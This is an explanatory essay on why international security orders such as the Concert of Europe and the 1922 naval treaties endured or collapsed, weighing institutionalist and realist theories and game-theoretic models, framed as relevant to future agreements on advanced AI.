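# How long international security orders last, and what that means for governing advanced technology

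## What a security order is, and two explanations of why one lasts

An international security order is a lasting pattern of restraint among major states on war, weapons or dangerous technology, together with the rules that support it. States have built such orders many times. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers of Europe agreed to settle the continent's disputes together, an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. Great powers are the few states strong enough to uphold or wreck an order. From 1922 to 1936, the main naval powers limited their fleets by treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed a series of nuclear arms treaties from 1972, the last of which lapsed in February 2026.

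Most of these arrangements ended within decades, and scholars disagree about why. Institutionalists think rules, inspections and regular meetings change what states do, so an order can outlive the circumstances that produced it. Realists think the rules reflect what the strongest states want at the time, and the order fails when those wants or the balance of power change. The dispute matters to anyone drafting an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence, who has to guess how long it will last and what would make it last longer.

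### Order as behaviour and order as rules

In its broadest sense, order is a stable pattern of behaviour that lets states predict one another's actions. Lascurettes and Poznansky (2021), in *International Order*, identify this as the common element in several recent definitions. They distinguish "thin" order, where states act predictably with few or no common rules, from "thick" order, where institutions, codified law or shared norms govern their dealings. But Dieudonné and Turner (2026), in *Writing International Order, Ordering Insecurity*, deny that state capabilities and institutions objectively make up an order.

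Political scientists call the rules a "regime", which in this sense does not mean a country's government. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the usual definition of a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge", written or unwritten, in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules prescribe or forbid specific acts, and procedures are the accepted ways of making joint decisions. In an arms treaty, the principle might be that an unlimited race endangers both sides, the norm that neither should seek a decisive lead, the rule a limit on the number of missiles, and the procedure a joint commission that meets twice a year to hear complaints.

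States can show restraint without a regime. Robert Jervis, whose work Krasner draws on, argued that a regime involves more than the pursuit of short-run self-interest. In the Korean War, the belligerents observed limits such as leaving certain sanctuaries unbombed. Jervis did not count this as a regime, because each side acted for its own immediate reasons and the behaviour changed when interests and power changed. He found few regimes in security affairs, where one side's gain is often the other's loss. His example of one that worked was the Concert of Europe.

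### Why scholars disagree about lifespans

An order has both rules and restraint, and the two can start and end at different times. States may show restraint for years before they sign anything, and may continue to do so after a treaty lapses. They may also stop observing a treaty that is still in force.

Krasner's account helps somewhat in judging when a regime has ended. A regime continues in a changed form if states alter its rules or procedures but keep its principles and norms. If they abandon those principles and norms, it has ended or been replaced by a different one. Short of that, a regime weakens when practice drifts away from its rules. Krasner uses the protection of diplomats as an example. Governments that bug embassies or give spies diplomatic cover weaken the regime, but they do so secretly, which suggests that they still accept the principle. Iran challenged the principle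 itself when groups acting with its government's approval seized American diplomats.

Applying these distinctions takes judgement, because they depend on what states intend and accept, which behaviour alone does not reveal. In world trade, for example, rich countries treated special preferences for poor ones as a temporary exception within the existing regime, while Third World spokespeople saw them as a change of the regime itself.

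Estimates of how long an order lasted can differ widely. *Explaining the emergence of great power concerts* (Miller, 1994) notes that most scholars date the Concert of Europe from 1815 to 1854 (39 years), when the Crimean War broke it, while some extend it in a weaker form to 1914 (99 years). *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) reports that some realists doubt it was ever more than high-minded rhetoric, which would make its duration zero.

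Orders that still exist pose a different problem, because their final length is unknown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, entered into force in 1970 and had lasted 56 years by 2026, but it may last much longer. Averaging only the orders that have ended will probably give too low a figure, because it leaves out the survivors, which include some of the longest-lived orders. Counting the survivors as though they ended today also gives too low a figure.

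### Regimes as a cause of restraint

In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) explains why self-interested states, with no authority above them, would want regimes. He compares regimes to contracts between parties with long-term aims. Such contracts leave much to later negotiation. Their main use is to give each party stable expectations about the others and to build working relationships through which the parties can adapt to new situations. They also make agreements easier to reach and reduce uncertainty. Keohane acknowledges that states frequently bend, break or renegotiate the rules, and that enforcement is rarely automatic.

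The effect could come about in several ways in security affairs. Inspections and data exchanges expose cheating sooner. A government that publicly breaks its word may make later partners more wary. Officials who meet regularly can clear up an ambiguous troop movement or missile test before it turns into a crisis. Jervis put most weight on reciprocity, in which a state gives up something now because it expects others to do the same for it later, even when no specific obligation binds them.

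This account implies that if regimes have an effect of their own, they should persist for a while after the conditions that produced them have gone. Keohane uses this point against the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that strong regimes depend on one dominant state and collapse as power fragments. He objects that the theory cannot explain why regimes change later than power does, or why some institutions last longer than others in the same field.

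### Regimes as a reflection of their members

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, plainly states the opposing view that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some capacity to hurt others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, all states want to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that states fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much relative power as they can get. In his account, states still cooperate, but warily, because each worries that its partner will gain more than it does or will cheat. They worry about cheating most in military affairs, where a partner's rapid build-up could lead to a decisive defeat.

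Rivals still sign arms control agreements in such a world, but the terms roughly follow the distribution of power, and the most powerful states shape institutions to keep or increase their share of power. Susan Strange, whom Krasner quotes as a representative of the sceptics, concluded that regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or the perception of national interest changes.

Mearsheimer's point about evidence is sound. Institutionalists had worked mainly on trade and the environment, and some of them conceded that the prospects for cooperation were poorer in security. Their findings about trade cannot be applied to security without further evidence. His historical example is weaker. The great powers cooperated a good deal in the forty years before 1914 and went to war anyway, which shows that cooperation may fail to prevent a war, but not whether their rules had any effect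 while they lasted.

The states behind a treaty can also change in ways other than their power. Miller compares the Concert with the Cold War, when no such arrangement formed, and concludes that the number of great powers is irrelevant to whether a concert emerges. He argues that it depends on the character of the states, because shared norms derive mainly from their types of government and their ideologies. If he is right, a revolution or an election could end an order even if the balance of power stayed the same.

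### When keeping a bargain pays

Krasner describes a position between the two camps, in which regimes matter under restrictive conditions, chiefly where states acting separately would all end up worse off than they need to be. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two states have agreed to limit an arsenal. If both comply for a year, each gets 3. If one secretly builds while the other complies, the builder gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. In a single round, a state does better by building whether the other complies (5 against 3) or builds (1 against 0), so both build and each gets 1 instead of 3.

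Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose each state values next year's payoff at nine tenths of this year's, because its leaders are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last. Suppose also that both follow what game theorists call a grim trigger, which means they comply until somebody cheats and then build forever. A state that always complies receives 3, then 2.7, then 2.43 and so on, for a total of 30. A state that cheats and whose rival notices after a year receives 5 once and then 1 a year, discounted at the same rate, for a total of 14. The bargain is self-enforcing, without a court or police force, because each state does better by complying, given how the other would respond to cheating.

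Much depends on how soon the rival notices. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, builds this delay into a more general model. In the example here, the condition for complying is

0.9^L ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

where L is the number of years before the cheating comes to light. Six years satisfies it and seven does not. The table gives the total from cheating, to compare with the 30 from complying. The right-hand column describes a state that expects 2.5 a year from an open race instead of 1, perhaps because it has grown stronger or because a new government minds the race less.

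| Years before the rival notices | Total from cheating, race worth 1 a year | Total from cheating, race worth 2.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 29.8 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 31.8 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 36.7 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 38.0 |

An institutionalist would read down the table. Verification, the means by which parties check on each other, can cut the delay from seven years to one and turn a bargain that neither party would keep into one that both will. A realist would read across it. With a delay of three years, the bargain holds in the middle column and fails in the right-hand one, although the treaty and the inspections are the same in both.

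How long an order lasts also depends on its terms. Fearon shows that equally powerful states can sustain an even deal more easily than a lopsided one, but that a weak state will accept lopsided terms because it has more to lose from having no agreement. This suggests that a weak state that catches up will no longer tolerate its old terms.

### The price of a long future

The more weight states give to later years, the more agreements they can sustain. For that reason, theorists of cooperation before Fearon had mostly treated a long future as helpful. Fearon pointed out that states have to choose a deal before they can keep it, and that many deals are usually possible, each better for one side than for the other.

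He models the choice as a war of attrition. Two states each prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each holds out for the one it likes better, and waiting hurts both. If the deal will last a long time, better terms are worth more and a year's delay matters less, so both hold out longer. In his worked case, each state's yearly loss from having no deal is five times the yearly difference in value between the two deals, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average wait is then one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 per cent. The average wait in his formula is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it is two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent.

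In Fearon's model, states also agree sooner when the date at which the gains from cooperation run out is nearer. The model does not establish that states will sign a treaty with a fixed term (one that lapses on a stated date unless renewed) more readily than a permanent one. They may, but the gains can outlast the treaty, and negotiators may expect the first terms to shape later ones. The model also allows only two possible deals, and Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no firm answer when states can offer compromises.

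### Easy pieces

States that expect cheating to wreck an agreement have little reason to negotiate seriously. Most of the negotiations historians can study are therefore between states that already believed they could make a deal hold. This is one source of the selection effect, the error of crediting a treaty with behaviour its members would have shown anyway, since only willing states joined.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) respond to scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally comply with treaties although punishment plays little part. Those scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, limited administrative capacity or events outside a government's control. Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply, but not that enforcement therefore hardly matters.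 They imagine a school board member who hears as few mistakes from orchestras that have lost three quarters of their rehearsals as from orchestras that have kept them all, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

For a treaty, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Permanent retaliation, the heaviest threat available, can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent. Among real agreements, they point to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, where most emission cuts came before ratification.

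Downs and colleagues admit that estimating what states would have done without a treaty is guesswork, and some treaties challenge their thesis. The US-Soviet agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that those cuts are usually measured against the conduct of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. That is plausible, and it fits the view that orders follow governments, but a critic could fairly object that the same kind of reply could be made about almost any deep treaty that works.

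A treaty that requires little of its members may last a long time, so long life alone is poor evidence that the rules had much effect. Researchers have tried to separate the two influences statistically across large numbers of treaties, but in a single case one has to look at what happened when circumstances changed.

### Three tests

A change of government in a major member can help show why an order lasts, but only if the new leaders want different things from their predecessors. They inherit the same treaty and inspectors. If the state keeps complying under leaders who once opposed the agreement, the rules, or the consequences of abandoning them, probably helped sustain compliance. If compliance stops soon after the change, the previous government's preferences look like the better explanation.

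One test of a security order is whether it survives a shift in power. Mearsheimer would expect its terms to follow the new balance, while Keohane would expect them to change only after a lag, and it is worth measuring how many years that lag lasts. Renegotiation makes it harder to measure how long an order lasts. By Krasner's definitions, an order survives if its members revise the ceilings but keep the underlying norms, even if little of the original text remains.

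Restraint and the treaty that requires it can end at different times. States that stay within the old limits after a treaty lapses probably had their own reasons for those limits, although an institutionalist can answer that years of inspection and consultation helped form those reasons. Once members start building what a treaty forbids, restraint has ended, even if the treaty is still legally in force.

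## The Concert of Europe, 1815 to 1853 or 1914

The Concert of Europe is hard to date because its members wrote down so little of it. After the Napoleonic Wars, five great powers (Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia and, from 1818, France) agreed to settle European questions together. They created no secretariat, inspectorate or voting rules. Lascurettes describes the Concert as an agreement among the leading statesmen of these powers to follow a few principles towards one another and to enforce them on the continent. The three men who did most to shape it were Klemens von Metternich, Austria's foreign minister; Viscount Castlereagh, Britain's foreign secretary; and Tsar Alexander I of Russia.

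### What the powers agreed, 1814 to 1818

The Concert grew out of a wartime alliance. At Chaumont in March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia promised to make peace with France only as a group, and each agreed to keep 150,000 troops in the field until then. They also pledged to keep the alliance for at least 20 years after the war, in case the French threat returned. According to Lascurettes, no state had ever made such a long commitment.

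Two months later, in a secret clause of the First Treaty of Paris, the four agreed to decide among themselves how to redistribute territory in Europe. Unaware of this, the smaller states sent delegations to the Congress of Vienna (September 1814 to June 1815) expecting to argue their claims, but found the great powers negotiating in private. The Congress ended with a Final Act that combined more than a hundred separate settlements into one treaty. The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, whom Lascurettes quotes, argues that this made every signatory responsible for the stability of the whole continent.

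After Napoleon returned from exile and lost at Waterloo, France signed a second peace in November 1815. On the same day, the four victors signed the Quadruple Alliance, in which they renewed the Chaumont pledge and promised to meet at "fixed periods" to consult on their common interests and on keeping the peace, but did not say how often. That September, Austria, Prussia and Russia had signed the Holy Alliance, a vague promise of brotherhood and mutual aid that Metternich later used to justify suppressing liberal revolutions.

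At Aix-la-Chapelle in October 1818, the allies ended their occupation of France and admitted it to the group. As a hedge, the original four also renewed their alliance against France and informed the French government in confidence. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, quotes a British memorandum from the same congress, according to which any state could respond if another broke the treaties, alone or with others, but none had a positive duty to do so.

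Lascurettes finds four principles in these agreements: the great powers held a special rank, they would change European borders only jointly, they would meet when disputes arose, and they would favour conservative governments over revolutionary ones.

### Belgium, 1830 to 1832

The negotiators at Vienna had joined Belgium to the Dutch kingdom as a barrier against France. The Belgians revolted in August 1830 and declared independence in October. The Dutch asked every great power except France for military help. Russia mobilised, but its army could reach Belgium only through Prussia, which would not let it pass. By the end of November Russia also had a rising in Poland to deal with. Prussia opposed Belgian independence, but France had warned that it would fight if Prussia intervened. The French government knew that annexing Belgium would mean war with all the other great powers.

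Representatives of all five powers met in London on 4 November. By late January 1831 they had agreed to separate Belgium from the Netherlands, specified a border and guaranteed Belgium's independence. They also promised one another not to seek territory, exclusive influence or separate advantages from the affair. Belgium would be permanently neutral, so it could still serve as a barrier. When the Belgians proposed a son of the French king, Louis-Philippe, for their throne, the king declined.

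The Dutch attacked Belgium on 2 August 1831. France marched in at Belgium's request, the Dutch withdrew, and the French stayed. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, wrote that "the French must go out of Belgium, or we shall have a general war". Prussia threatened to move troops into the Rhineland. The British ambassador in Paris, backed by his Austrian, Prussian and Russian colleagues, persuaded the French government to pull out in September.

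The conference proposed a fuller settlement that October, but a year later the Dutch still rejected it and held Antwerp. Britain and France then agreed to force them out. Russia left the conference, and Austria and Prussia protested, but none of the three intervened. French troops crossed the border on 15 November 1832 while British ships blockaded the river Scheldt. The French forces went home three days after the Dutch surrendered. The Dutch did not sign a final treaty until April 1839.

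All five powers had written the original terms, but two of them enforced them over the objections of the other three. A formal unanimity rule would have prevented this, and Lascurettes thinks it would have deadlocked the Concert by 1820.

### The record

Lascurettes lists 26 meetings between 1814 and 1913. He counts conferences of ambassadors as well as congresses, which rulers or their foreign ministers attended in person. There were fewer than ten congresses. The list includes a meeting that Metternich proposed for Vienna in 1839 but that never took place. Half of the 26 began after 1853, so the powers continued to meet after the Concert had stopped preventing wars between them.

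No European state ceased to exist between 1815 and 1859, according to Tanisha Fazal's data, which Lascurettes cites. The few that disappeared later in the century did so during the unification of Italy and Germany.

The evidence that war became rarer under the Concert is mixed. Drawing on lists by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti, Slantchev counts 34 European conflicts from 1715 to 1814. Territory was at issue in 23 of them, and great powers fought each other 20 times. For the Concert era he counts 13 conflicts, five of them involving territorial claims, and only one war between great powers, the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856. If that era lasted about forty years, there were roughly three conflicts a decade, not much below the earlier rate. Lascurettes uses other data, in which wars did become rarer, as well as shorter and less deadly. On either count, the clearest change is that the great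 powers did not fight one another for 38 years.

France fought Austria in 1859, Prussia fought Austria in 1866, and France and Prussia went to war in 1870. From 1871 to 1914 the great powers again fought no war against each other in Europe. This second peace lasted 43 years, longer than the first, but few scholars credit it to the Vienna settlement. A long peace between great powers is therefore weak evidence that a particular order is working.

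### Four dates for the end

| Proposed end | Main evidence | Years from 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1822 | Britain breaks with the conservative powers over revolutions; regular congresses stop | 5–7 |
| 1848 | Revolutions remove Metternich and bring in leaders more answerable to the public | 33 |
| 1853–1856 | Great powers go to war with each other and impose a harsh peace on Russia | 38–41 |
| 1914 | Great-power conferences continue until 1913 | 99 |

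The case that the Concert ended in the early 1820s begins with revolts in Spain and Naples. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that a state would lose its place in the European alliance if its government changed through revolution and the change threatened other states. The powers would bring it back, by force if necessary. Britain refused to sign. Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, accepted that Austria might intervene in Naples, which lay within its sphere, but rejected a general right to put down revolutions. George Canning, who succeeded him in 1822, welcomed the split and summed up the new position as "Every nation for itself and God for us all!" The congress at Verona that year was the last held under the powers' promise to meet regularly, which they had kept for only seven years.

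This breach was serious but limited. Castlereagh had told Britain's ambassadors that the disagreement would not affect cooperation on anything else, and the five powers worked together on Belgium a decade later. Lascurettes concludes that they had tacitly agreed to disagree about revolutions.

Those who date the Concert's end to 1914 can point to conferences that settled disputes over Luxembourg in 1867 and Morocco in 1906. But several of the later conferences accomplished little or only accepted what a state had already done. In 1864 a London conference failed to stop Prussia and Austria from taking the duchy of Schleswig from Denmark. In 1871 another cancelled restrictions in the Black Sea that Russia had already repudiated. Lascurettes judges that by 1856 the great powers still had their special rank and a weakened habit of meeting, but no longer settled territorial questions together,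 which had been the Concert's central principle. By Krasner's criterion, under which a regime ends when its members abandon its principles, the Concert also ended in the 1850s.

Choosing between 1848 and 1853 as the end date is harder. The choice depends on whether the Crimean War destroyed a working order or showed that the order had already failed, which in turn depends on what had sustained it.

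### A change of outlook or a change of incentives

The historian Paul Schroeder gave the most ambitious explanation. In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994) and several articles, he argued that the statesmen of 1815 had learned from a generation of war that the old diplomacy of grabbing territory and matching each other's gains led to disaster. They came to accept new rules, including restraint, respect for law and a secure place for each state. Schroeder thought power was still unequal, with Britain and Russia dominating Europe, but he considered their dominance relatively benign. He pointed out that small states had never been so safe from conquest by a great power, and that diplomats repeatedly agreed on solutions to the kinds of disputes their 18th-century predecessors had failed to settle.

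*From Balance to Concert* (Jervis 1985) explains the Concert while assuming that states remained self-interested. Ordinary balance-of-power politics assumes that war is a normal tool of policy and that any state may ally with any other. A long war against a state seeking to dominate the others undermines both assumptions, because the victors fear another war more and do not regard the defeated state as a normal ally. Each victor therefore has more to lose if the coalition breaks up, less to fear if another member defects, and less to gain from defecting itself. Frequent contact also gives them early warning of a defection. In the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma, an open race becomes less attractive and each side notices the other's cheating sooner.

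Slantchev rejects both accounts. He objects that Schroeder describes the new behaviour without explaining why preferences changed, or why they changed back after 1853. Against Jervis, he argues that the experience of war had not made the victors unusually close, and that they were quite willing to treat France as an ally. His evidence is the dispute over Poland and Saxony during the Congress of Vienna. Alexander wanted Poland, had 200,000 men there and challenged the others to drive him out. Prussia demanded all of Saxony in compensation and threatened war. On 3 January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France, which they had defeated only months before.

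His own explanation is that the map had changed. He assumes that states still wanted much the same things as in the 18th century. He notes that after 1713 a victorious coalition had also signed treaties, brought France back into the system, formed a Quadruple Alliance and held conferences, yet a century of wars followed. At that time Germany consisted of hundreds of small states, which larger ones could seize or trade, while Austria and Prussia had scattered lands that tempted their neighbours. The negotiators at Vienna restored only 38 of more than 350 German states. They also surrounded France with stronger neighbours by enlarging the Dutch kingdom, placing Prussian troops on the Rhine and establishing Austrian rule in northern Italy.

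Any French advance would now hurt some group of states strong enough to resist it. Britain and Russia, which nobody could deter, had received most of what they wanted and had little reason to upset the arrangement. This made the settlement self-enforcing. It required no general promise to punish aggression, because the states hurt by a particular move would oppose it themselves.

Slantchev specifies what evidence would count against his theory, which is useful because the theory concerns threats that states seldom carry out. If Britain or Russia had tried to redraw the European map, that would suggest they were not satisfied with the settlement. Unopposed gains by France or Prussia would suggest that the borders mattered less than he claims. He expects the dissatisfied powers to test the settlement occasionally and to retreat when they meet resistance.

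In 1840 France backed Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, against the Ottoman sultan, and the other four powers revived the Quadruple Alliance to impose terms on him. France mobilised nearly half a million men, but King Louis-Philippe then declared himself against war, forced his belligerent chief minister, Adolphe Thiers, to resign, and gave way. The four allies acted together even though the 20-year commitment they made at Chaumont and renewed in 1815 had expired about five years earlier. Their cooperation is therefore better evidence of a common interest than of a binding commitment.

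The comparison with the 18th century is hard to interpret because the map and the severity of the preceding war both differed. Jervis emphasises the severity of the war. Slantchev answers that other great wars, such as those that ended in 1648 and 1763, did not make states give up war as a tool. He may be right, but there are too few peace settlements to separate the effect of the map from the effect of the war.

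### What the meetings themselves added

Most of these arguments would hold even if the powers had never met, but Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, asks what difference the meetings made. Five states that deal with one another only in pairs need ten meetings before each has spoken to every other, while in one room they can exchange threats and offers in a day. He calls the Concert the first forum in which great powers managed crises together in peacetime. That is hard to reconcile with Slantchev's statement that states had tried collective management through conferences after 1713, though the answer may depend on which meetings one counts.

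Lindley uses the first partition of Poland in 1772 as a comparison case. Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed on it without a forum, through about three years of bilateral talks, rumours and leaks. States could therefore reach a complicated bargain without a forum, though a forum might have helped them reach it faster. He then examines how the Concert handled five crises from 1814 to the 1830s.

He finds the clearest effect in the quarrel over Poland and Saxony. Castlereagh met Alexander on 4 January 1815, the day after signing the secret alliance. When the tsar asked whether the rumours of a treaty were true, Castlereagh's answer left him in little doubt that they were. Russia stopped supporting Prussia's claim to the whole of Saxony, and Prussia settled for two fifths of it plus land on the Rhine. Such a threat could hardly have been made, leaked and understood so quickly before the powers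 met in one place.

In other crises the meetings mattered less. At Troppau they mainly brought Britain's disagreement into the open. During the Belgian affair, ambassadors in Paris put the decisive pressure on France in 1831 while the conference was sitting in London. Lindley rates the evidence that the Concert improved the flow of information as moderate. He finds almost no sign that better information calmed unjustified fears, one of the main benefits institutionalists expect from it. Usually it let states threaten each other more clearly, and the weaker side backed down before anyone miscalculated.

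This is a real but modest effect of an institution. A threat deters only if the other side hears of it in time. The effect does not require any change in what states want, so it fits Slantchev's account better than Schroeder's.

### Greece and the sceptics

Some scholars doubt that the Concert restrained anybody. Their main evidence comes from the Ottoman Empire, where Greek subjects rebelled in 1821. Russia, which considered itself the protector of Orthodox Christians, broke off relations with the Ottomans that July. No coalition could have stopped Russia from going to war.

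Metternich and Castlereagh instead reminded the tsar of his promises not to act alone and urged him not to wreck the alliance he had helped to create. Metternich also sent him slanted police reports that depicted the rebels as part of a revolutionary movement across Europe. By the middle of 1822, Alexander had decided against war. Schroeder considered this a plain case of a state giving up material gains for a principle, while Henry Kissinger portrayed the tsar as Metternich's dupe. Lindley takes a position between the two, counting the episode among the clearest cases of a Concert norm changing what a state did, even though Metternich exploited that norm as part of a deception.

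Alexander died in 1825, and his brother Nicholas I was less patient. In 1827 he joined Britain and France in demanding self-government for Greece, and in 1828 he went to war with the Ottomans and won. But the three powers had agreed to seek no territory or exclusive influence in Greece. They made it an independent kingdom and chose a ruler from outside their own royal families. Russia was less restrained under Nicholas, but it still cooperated with the other powers.

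Korina Kagan studied the great powers' conduct towards the Ottoman Empire from 1821 to 1841 and found much hard bargaining for advantage. Because institutionalists often cite the Concert, she concluded that her findings "deprive institutionalism of its strongest case in the security area". Matthew Rendall used the balance of power to explain Russian policy during the Greek revolt, but accepted that the powers were content with the status quo.

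Both challenge the idea that shared rules governed great-power behaviour, but they are less persuasive against the Concert as a whole. The Vienna settlement did not cover Ottoman lands, and Rendall himself observed that the powers often disagreed about whether its norms applied there. Kagan therefore tested the Concert where it was weakest. The size of the armies also counts against a balance-of-power explanation. According to figures Slantchev cites, Russia had 800,000 men under arms in 1816, while Austria, France and Prussia had 482,000 between them. Those three could not have balanced Russia without Britain, whose strength was mainly at sea. Anyone who thinks the Concert was an illusion also has to explain why the great powers fought four wars against each other between 1853 and 1871, after fighting none in the previous 38 years.

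### Why it collapsed

The Crimean War began with a quarrel between France and Russia over the rights of Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Russian troops entered Ottoman territory in July 1853. The other four great powers drafted a compromise at Vienna, but the sultan rejected it. Slantchev writes that Britain and France had themselves been working against it. The two countries then fought Russia and won. The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea.

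Lindley's argument passes this test because its claims are modest. The powers had a forum in 1853 and used it. They could learn there what the others wanted, but the forum could not make them willing to settle.

Lascurettes traces the collapse to the revolutions of 1848 and treats the Crimean War as a symptom of the decline. Castlereagh and Alexander were long dead, and an uprising in Vienna drove out Metternich, the last of the founders. In France a republic replaced the monarchy, with Napoleon's nephew, Louis Napoleon, as its president. The new generation had little experience of the Concert and little trust in one another. They were also more answerable to the public. Castlereagh had kept working with foreign autocrats even though he was so unpopular that people reportedly hissed at his coffin. Leaders after 1848 found it harder to justify sacrificing an immediate national interest for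 governments their voters detested. Each time one power made a unilateral gain, it became easier for the others to do the same.

Schroeder's theory does not explain why restraint faded. One possible explanation is that one generation had learned restraint from experience, and it faded when that generation left office. Schroeder himself blamed Britain and France for breaking the Concert's most basic rule, that its members should not humiliate one another.

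Two of the most important people, however, were not new. Nicholas I, whom Lascurettes holds more responsible for the war than anyone else, had been tsar since 1825, and Palmerston had dominated British foreign policy since the 1830s. The argument works better for France and Austria. Cooperation also continued for several years after 1848. Russia helped Austria defeat a Hungarian rebellion and then withdrew its troops. Russia, Britain and France together warned Prussia against invading Denmark, and a conference in London restored the previous arrangement. In 1850 Prussia dropped a plan to unite much of central Europe under its leadership after Austria mobilised against it.

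Jervis's theory implies a slower decay, as memories of the great war fade and the defeated state becomes an acceptable ally. Britain did fight beside France in the Crimea, but the two had already acted together over Belgium in 1832, and the old coalition lined up against France again in 1840. The theory explains why a concert might weaken over time better than it explains why this one broke in 1853.

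Slantchev argues that the Crimean War itself damaged the settlement of 1815. Napoleon III could not challenge the settlement directly, so he set out to turn Russia against it. The Ottoman Empire gave him the opportunity, because British and Russian interests clashed there and the treaties of 1815 did not apply. After its defeat, Russia wanted to carry out reforms at home and overturn a humiliating peace, and it no longer had a reason to protect Austria or restrain Prussia. France attacked Austria in Italy three years after the peace. In 1870, while France and Prussia were at war, Russia repudiated the peace's Black Sea terms, which had lasted 14 years.

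He supports this by comparing two crises over Schleswig and the neighbouring duchy of Holstein. Each began when Denmark tried to tighten its hold on Schleswig through a new constitution, and each time Prussia sided with the Germans there. In 1848 Russia threatened Prussia, and Prussia sought an armistice. In 1864 Russia made no such threat, and Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out. The comparison is good evidence that Russian support had held the settlement together, although Prussia also had Austria as an ally in 1864.

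Slantchev explains what followed the Crimean War better than why it broke out. The map of Europe was much the same in 1853 as in 1841, when the powers had settled an Ottoman crisis without fighting each other, so something else must have changed. He himself points to Napoleon III's ambitions and Nicholas I's mistaken belief that he could act with impunity. This explanation relies on individual leaders, which brings him closer to Lascurettes than his theory suggests.

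### Rules or states

Of the three tests in the previous section, a change of government is the most informative here. France had revolutions in 1830 and 1848, and both new governments kept to the borders of 1815. The republic of 1848 did so even while it repudiated the treaties. Its leaders had not written the rules and did not accept them, so the likely reaction of the other powers explains their restraint better than belief in the rules does. Restraint ended because some of the powers came to want different things. A shift in power does not explain the timing, because the balance between them had not yet changed much. Prussia's industrial rise came mostly after the Crimean War, though Slantchev doubts that the settlement could have contained it for long.

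Realists therefore have the stronger explanation of why the Concert lasted, with two qualifications. Meetings sometimes prevented a miscalculation that could have led to war, and Alexander's restraint over Greece is hard to explain without his attachment to the alliance.

Lascurettes gives rules and habits more credit, but he thinks they depended on a small circle of leaders who could ignore public opinion. He advises anyone building a similar order today to win the public over or shield the negotiations from it. Slantchev would reply that new leaders behave much like old ones as long as their incentives stay the same. He advises giving the strongest members a large enough stake that they prefer the order to any alternative, and recognising the danger in any rivalry between them that the agreement doesn't cover.

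## The naval limitation treaties, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was far more exact than anything the members of the Concert signed. It limited battleships, the leading military technology of the time, by weight and by the calibre of their guns, and it barred signatories from leaving before a set date. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it. In 1930 the United States, the British Empire and Japan agreed in London to limit smaller warships as well. The fleet limits in both treaties ended on 31 December 1936.

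### What the five powers gave up

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large warship-building programmes. *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, an article on the military news site StrategyPage, projects that by 1926 Britain would have had 51 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the United States 35 and Japan 26. The three navies would have completed 43 of these ships from 1920 onwards.

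Governments already had reasons to build fewer warships. According to the U.S. Navy, voters in Britain, France and Italy disliked high defence spending, and leaders expected to gain from limiting it. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993) notes that most scholars stress Britain's economic weakness when explaining why it accepted the limits. The selection effect clearly applies here, since parliaments might have cancelled some of the 43 ships without any treaty, though probably not all of them.

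The treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), contains these ceilings:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the US figure | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
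| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The powers abandoned their building programmes and agreed to lay down no more capital ships until November 1931, ten years after the conference opened, except that the United States could finish two ships, Britain could build two new ones, and France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927. Each navy had to make its surplus ships unfit for war within six months of the treaty taking effect and finish scrapping them within eighteen months. The United States initially kept 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10.

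A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The limits on total carrier tonnage were well above what any navy had in 1922, so navies could still build many more carriers.

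The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The Americans could fortify Hawaii but not the Philippines or Guam. This made Japan's 60 per cent limit less of a disadvantage, because an American fleet in the western Pacific would be fighting far from a fully equipped base.

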